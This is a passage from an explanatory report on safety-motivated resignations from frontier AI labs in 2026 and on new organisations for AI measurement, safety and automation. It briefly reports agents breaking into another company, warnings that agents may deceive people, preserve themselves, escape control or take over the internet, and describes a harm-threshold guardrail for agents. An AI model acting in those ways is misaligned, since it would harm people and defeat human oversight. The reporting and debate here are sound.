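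Coxon gives two examples of agents working without people. His example of speed is OpenAI's announcement that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous mathematical question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI ran roughly 10,000 agents at once for 88 hours, or about a century of combined running time. Coxon fears that similar progress in AI research would speed up further progress. His example of the lack of control is the break-in at Hugging Face.

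He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", and said that Anthropic's staff understand the risks but race anyway because they think no rival would be as responsible (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*). Although he charges that neither company acts responsibly, he says in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He expects the pressure to race to make companies cut corners later.

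Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity vested. The company was preparing for a stock market listing at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, so leaving probably cost him a lot of money. This is good evidence that he is sincere, though it doesn't make his forecast more accurate. He still owns equity in OpenAI.

Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that neither company immediately answered the Associated Press's request for comment. Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Some of its staff replied for themselves, including Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team. He wrote that Coxon was correct, that he personally put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, and that Anthropic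 did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), which notes that he published a plan to keep building as well. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns* reports his warning that swarms of rogue agents could take over the internet in as little as six months. Coxon and Amodei seem to disagree less about the danger than about whether a company that recognises it should keep competing to build AI.

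David Robinson objected to how OpenAI manages risk. He had worked there for three and a half years and written the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October, he said that the company's culture was broken and that its sprint from launch to launch left too little room for care.

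Robinson rejects the argument that developers learn to make agents safe by releasing them in small steps and correcting faults. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as saying that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as systems become more capable. He thinks new laws won't be enough, and he wants labs to work like nuclear power plants and busy airports, which have backup systems so that one person's mistake doesn't cause a disaster.

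OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures. In the preceding weeks it had cancelled its latest model because of problems found in testing, and had stopped training its most advanced models. These costly steps are evidence against the claim that it cares only about the next launch. But Robinson can answer that they came after agents had broken into another company, which is the pattern he criticises. His comparison with nuclear plants also has a weakness. Engineers can build backups for a reactor because they know a good deal about how reactors fail, whereas Robinson himself says that controlling autonomous agents will require a new science.

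### Whether safety-minded staff should leave

On 8 October 2026 Yoshua Bengio published an open letter to AI researchers, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). He argues that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing a dangerous race enough, and that it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He rejects the claims that the United States must automate AI research before China does and that each company must do so before its rivals. He also doubts that governments will regulate in time, even though the companies ask them to.

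Bengio argues partly from his own experience. For years he played down colleagues' warnings because he needed to believe his work was harmless. He suspects that people at the labs may be doing the same, and asks them to reflect honestly on whether they want to take part. His warning about bias is fair, but people who leave can also persuade themselves that they made the right choice. Bengio is also recruiting for LawZero, the nonprofit he founded, which needs "time, and people like you".

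He concedes that there are real reasons to stay, above all that employees have far more information and resources than the public. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in late August, gives another reason in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), which is that many safety researchers fear less conscientious people will replace them if they leave. A warning also carries more weight when it comes from a current employee. When Hubinger supported Coxon, readers couldn't dismiss Hubinger as a former employee with a grievance.

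The argument about replacement depends on the researcher's job. The harder it is for a company to replace a pretraining researcher like Coxon, the more his departure slows the race, which is what he wants. When a safety researcher who is hard to replace leaves, however, the company loses safety work. Bengio's advice is therefore most convincing for people who worry about safety but work on making models more capable. For safety researchers, how convincing it is depends on whether they could do comparable work outside the company, without access to the strongest models.

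Agents will probably reduce the influence researchers have through threatening to resign, because the more research a company can do without its staff, the less a resignation slows it down. Someone who expects full automation in 2027 therefore has a reason to use that influence now. The same forecast gives careful people a reason to stay, since somebody has to check the agents' work, and a company with fewer human researchers will depend more on the judgement of those who remain.

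Benton chose a middle course and is joining METR. He thinks politicians won't restrain AI companies as long as outsiders can't see inside them, because a company could go through an intelligence explosion or lose control of its systems without the public knowing. He would count it as a possible win if AI progress merely continued at today's pace. METR's autumn visit to Anthropic showed a weakness in his plan, which is that the company decides what access an outside evaluator gets and what it may publish.

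Most people who worry seem to stay in their jobs. Nolan reports that over 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed a July letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development, while Coxon, Benton and Robinson are only three people who left. Signing a letter is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning, and signatories may think it does more good. Coxon's explanation is bleaker. Many colleagues with whom he discussed his decision broadly agreed about the risks, but he also found an "atmosphere of almost resignation", in which people accept the race and try to make their own part of it as safe as they can.

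### Other departures, and moves into the labs

Researchers were leaving labs over safety long before agents could do long tasks. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, lists several, including Geoffrey Hinton, Jan Leike and Mrinank Sharma. Others left for reasons that have little to do with how long an agent can work. Goldman (2026) reports in *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about surveillance and autonomous weapons* that Caitlin Kalinowski, who ran OpenAI's robotics operations, left in March 2026 over the company's dealings with the Pentagon. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, told Fortune (2024) that he thought the company was "fairly close" to developing AGI but not ready for the consequences.

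The table sets these departures beside the longest time horizon of their day.

| Person | Company and date | Longest 50% horizon then | Stated concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | Google, May 2023 | about 4 minutes | Wanted to speak freely about AI risk |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI, April 2024 | under 40 minutes | OpenAI not ready for AGI |
| Jan Leike | OpenAI, May 2024 | under 40 minutes | Products took priority over safety |
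| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic, February 2026 | about 12 hours | "The world is in peril" |
| Caitlin Kalinowski | OpenAI, March 2026 | about 12 hours | Surveillance and autonomous weapons |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, September 2026 | at least 16 hours | Faster progress, not under control |
| David Robinson | OpenAI, October 2026 | at least 16 hours | A culture without enough care |

Leike's complaint in 2024 is close to Robinson's in 2026, although horizons had grown at least 24-fold in between. In 2022, when the best models could do tasks of about half a minute, the typical machine-learning researcher in a survey that Nolan cites already put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe outcome at 5%, or 10% when asked specifically about losing control of AI. So long-running agents did not start these worries, though they may have made them feel urgent to people like Coxon, who didn't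 work on safety.

Coxon's posts drew 169 million views by paddo's count, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's. Lichtenberg thinks the public was more ready to listen, partly because opposition to data centres had grown. He also describes how a belief can spread because people keep hearing it, whether or not it is true. View counts are weak evidence of how many researchers agree.

Many people who leave a lab over safety stay in the industry. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports where two of OpenAI's former safety leaders went. John Schulman, who led alignment work, left for Anthropic in August 2024 and moved to the startup Thinking Machines the following February. Lilian Weng also went to Thinking Machines. Coxon had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic only months before he resigned. Counting resignations without tracking where people go next would overstate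 how many are abandoning AI development.

A belief that AI will soon improve itself can also lead people to join the labs. In Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, Ball, an AI policy analyst, says he couldn't think clearly about frontier labs as a new centre of political and economic power without working at one. He expects companies to make the most important decisions, including those about recursive self-improvement, before they release anything, so laws that apply only at release would miss them. Benton draws the opposite practical conclusion from nearly the same premise.

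Other moves are harder to interpret. City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could 'kill all humans'* reports that Matt Clifford, who wrote the British government's plan for AI, was stepping down as chair of its research agency, ARIA, after taking a full-time job at Anthropic. MPs had criticised the potential conflict of interest, which explains why he left ARIA but not why he wanted to join Anthropic. Pay, interesting work and the chance to influence events could all attract someone with no view of time horizons.

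In 2025 the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to do good through their careers, decided to focus on the arrival of AGI, which it thought could come by 2030. On that timeline, a five-year PhD begun in autumn 2026 might finish too late to be useful. A student who trusts the 2050 median from the Forecasting Research Institute's experts would have nearly 20 years to work between finishing one and that date. Someone unsure which forecast to believe could choose a project that produces useful results early, or one they could leave for a job if progress is fast.

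The evidence on whether students follow such advice is only anecdotal. Lab researchers told Field and colleagues that believers were leaving universities for frontier labs, but nobody counted them. Even a clear fall in computer science enrolment would be hard to interpret, because students may avoid the subject for fear of unemployment without having any view on self-improving AI.

### Organisations for measurement, forecasting and safety

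METR began as a team led by Beth Barnes at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and became independent in December 2023. Before GPT-4's release in March 2023, the team had tested whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. GPT-4 had a time horizon of a few minutes, so METR's founders were preparing for autonomous agents well before any agent could do a day's work. Agents' later successes help explain METR's growth rather than its founding, because METR needs more staff and longer tasks to keep up with them.

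Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project after leaving OpenAI. He had been prepared to give up equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth rather than sign an agreement not to criticise the company. Fortune reported his reasons in August 2024, eight months before the scenario *AI 2027* made his group well known, so he didn't invent them later to suit his new role. Agents at the time could do only short tasks, so he was acting on a forecast. His group has in turn influenced other careers, including that of Coxon, who told TIME that he hopes to do similar work, showing people what the world will look like.

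Bengio founded LawZero in Montreal in 2025 to develop AI that is safe by design, and it launched publicly in June. He had explained his motive in an April talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (Bengio, 2025), warning that agents might deceive people, act to preserve themselves and escape human control.

Bengio's alternative is a "Scientist AI", which tries to understand the world and has no goals of its own. It could also act as a guardrail for agents built by others. When an agent proposes an action, the Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action will cause harm, and the system blocks the action if

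P(harm | action) > limit

People would set the limit on acceptable risk, and an agent running unattended for weeks could not take any action that the Scientist AI rated above it. The method depends on those risk estimates being honest and accurate, even for actions that nobody has tried before.

The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports that the governments of Canada and Germany have given LawZero CAN$300 million. Bengio mentions "more than $200 million", which is about the same in US dollars, and says he has a plan to raise billions more. He has since extended the design and believes an honest predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Critics doubt the approach would be that solid in practice. They also point out that frontier models are improving so fast, and cost so much to match, that a Scientist AI may arrive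 too late to matter.

The case for AVERI, Miles Brundage's auditing institute, depends less directly on what agents can do, because independent audits would be useful even if time horizons stopped growing. When Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024, he said he wanted more independence and more freedom to publish, and thought he could achieve more in the nonprofit sector.

### Companies that want to automate work and research

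Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett announced Mechanize in April 2025, a company that aimed to automate all work. They said that the models of the time were unreliable and couldn't carry out long plans without going astray, and they treated this weakness as a business opportunity. Mechanize would build simulated workplaces where labs could train and test agents. The founders also expected automation to make the world vastly richer, and pointed out that the world's workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year.

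Liam Fedus, formerly of OpenAI, and Ekin Dogus Cubuk, formerly of Google DeepMind, introduced Periodic Labs in September 2025 with $300 million from investors. The company aims to automate science by building AI scientists and automated laboratories for them to use. This plan responds to the limits of training AI on tasks that a program can check. A program can score code within minutes, but testing a claim about a new material requires an experiment, so the company intends to run the experiments itself and learn from the results.

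Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, who had worked on AI chip design at Google, founded Ricursive Intelligence in 2025 to apply self-improvement to hardware. AI would design better chips, which would then train better AI. Faster design would remove only part of the years-long wait for new chips, because factories would still need time to make them.

| Organisation | Began | Founders | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
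| METR | Independent since December 2023 | Beth Barnes | Sought about $15 million for 2026 |
| AI Futures Project | 2024 | Daniel Kokotajlo | – |
| LawZero | 2025 | Yoshua Bengio | CAN$300 million from two governments |
| Mechanize | April 2025 | Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil, Matthew Barnett | – |
| Periodic Labs | 2025 | Liam Fedus, Ekin Dogus Cubuk | $300 million in its first round |
| Ricursive Intelligence | 2025 | Anna Goldie, Azalia Mirhoseini | $335 million in its first two rounds |

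Belief in autonomous AI doesn't by itself explain why so many such companies appeared in 2025. Investors were eager to fund well-known AI researchers, and Periodic Labs raised more in its first round than LawZero received from two governments. A founder who privately thought full automation was decades away could still have taken the money, because partial automation would be profitable too. An ambitious goal also helps a startup attract staff and investors, so announcing one is weaker evidence of belief than Kokotajlo's willingness to lose most of his family's wealth.

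Money alone doesn't explain these founders' choices. Fedus and Cubuk could have raised funds for many kinds of AI company, and they chose one that needs expensive laboratories. Mechanize's founders had spent years at Epoch AI studying trends in AI and its possible effects on the economy, so they didn't invent their interest in automation to attract investors. But Mechanize sells training environments to AI labs, which would pay for good ones whether or not anyone expected agents to take over all work.
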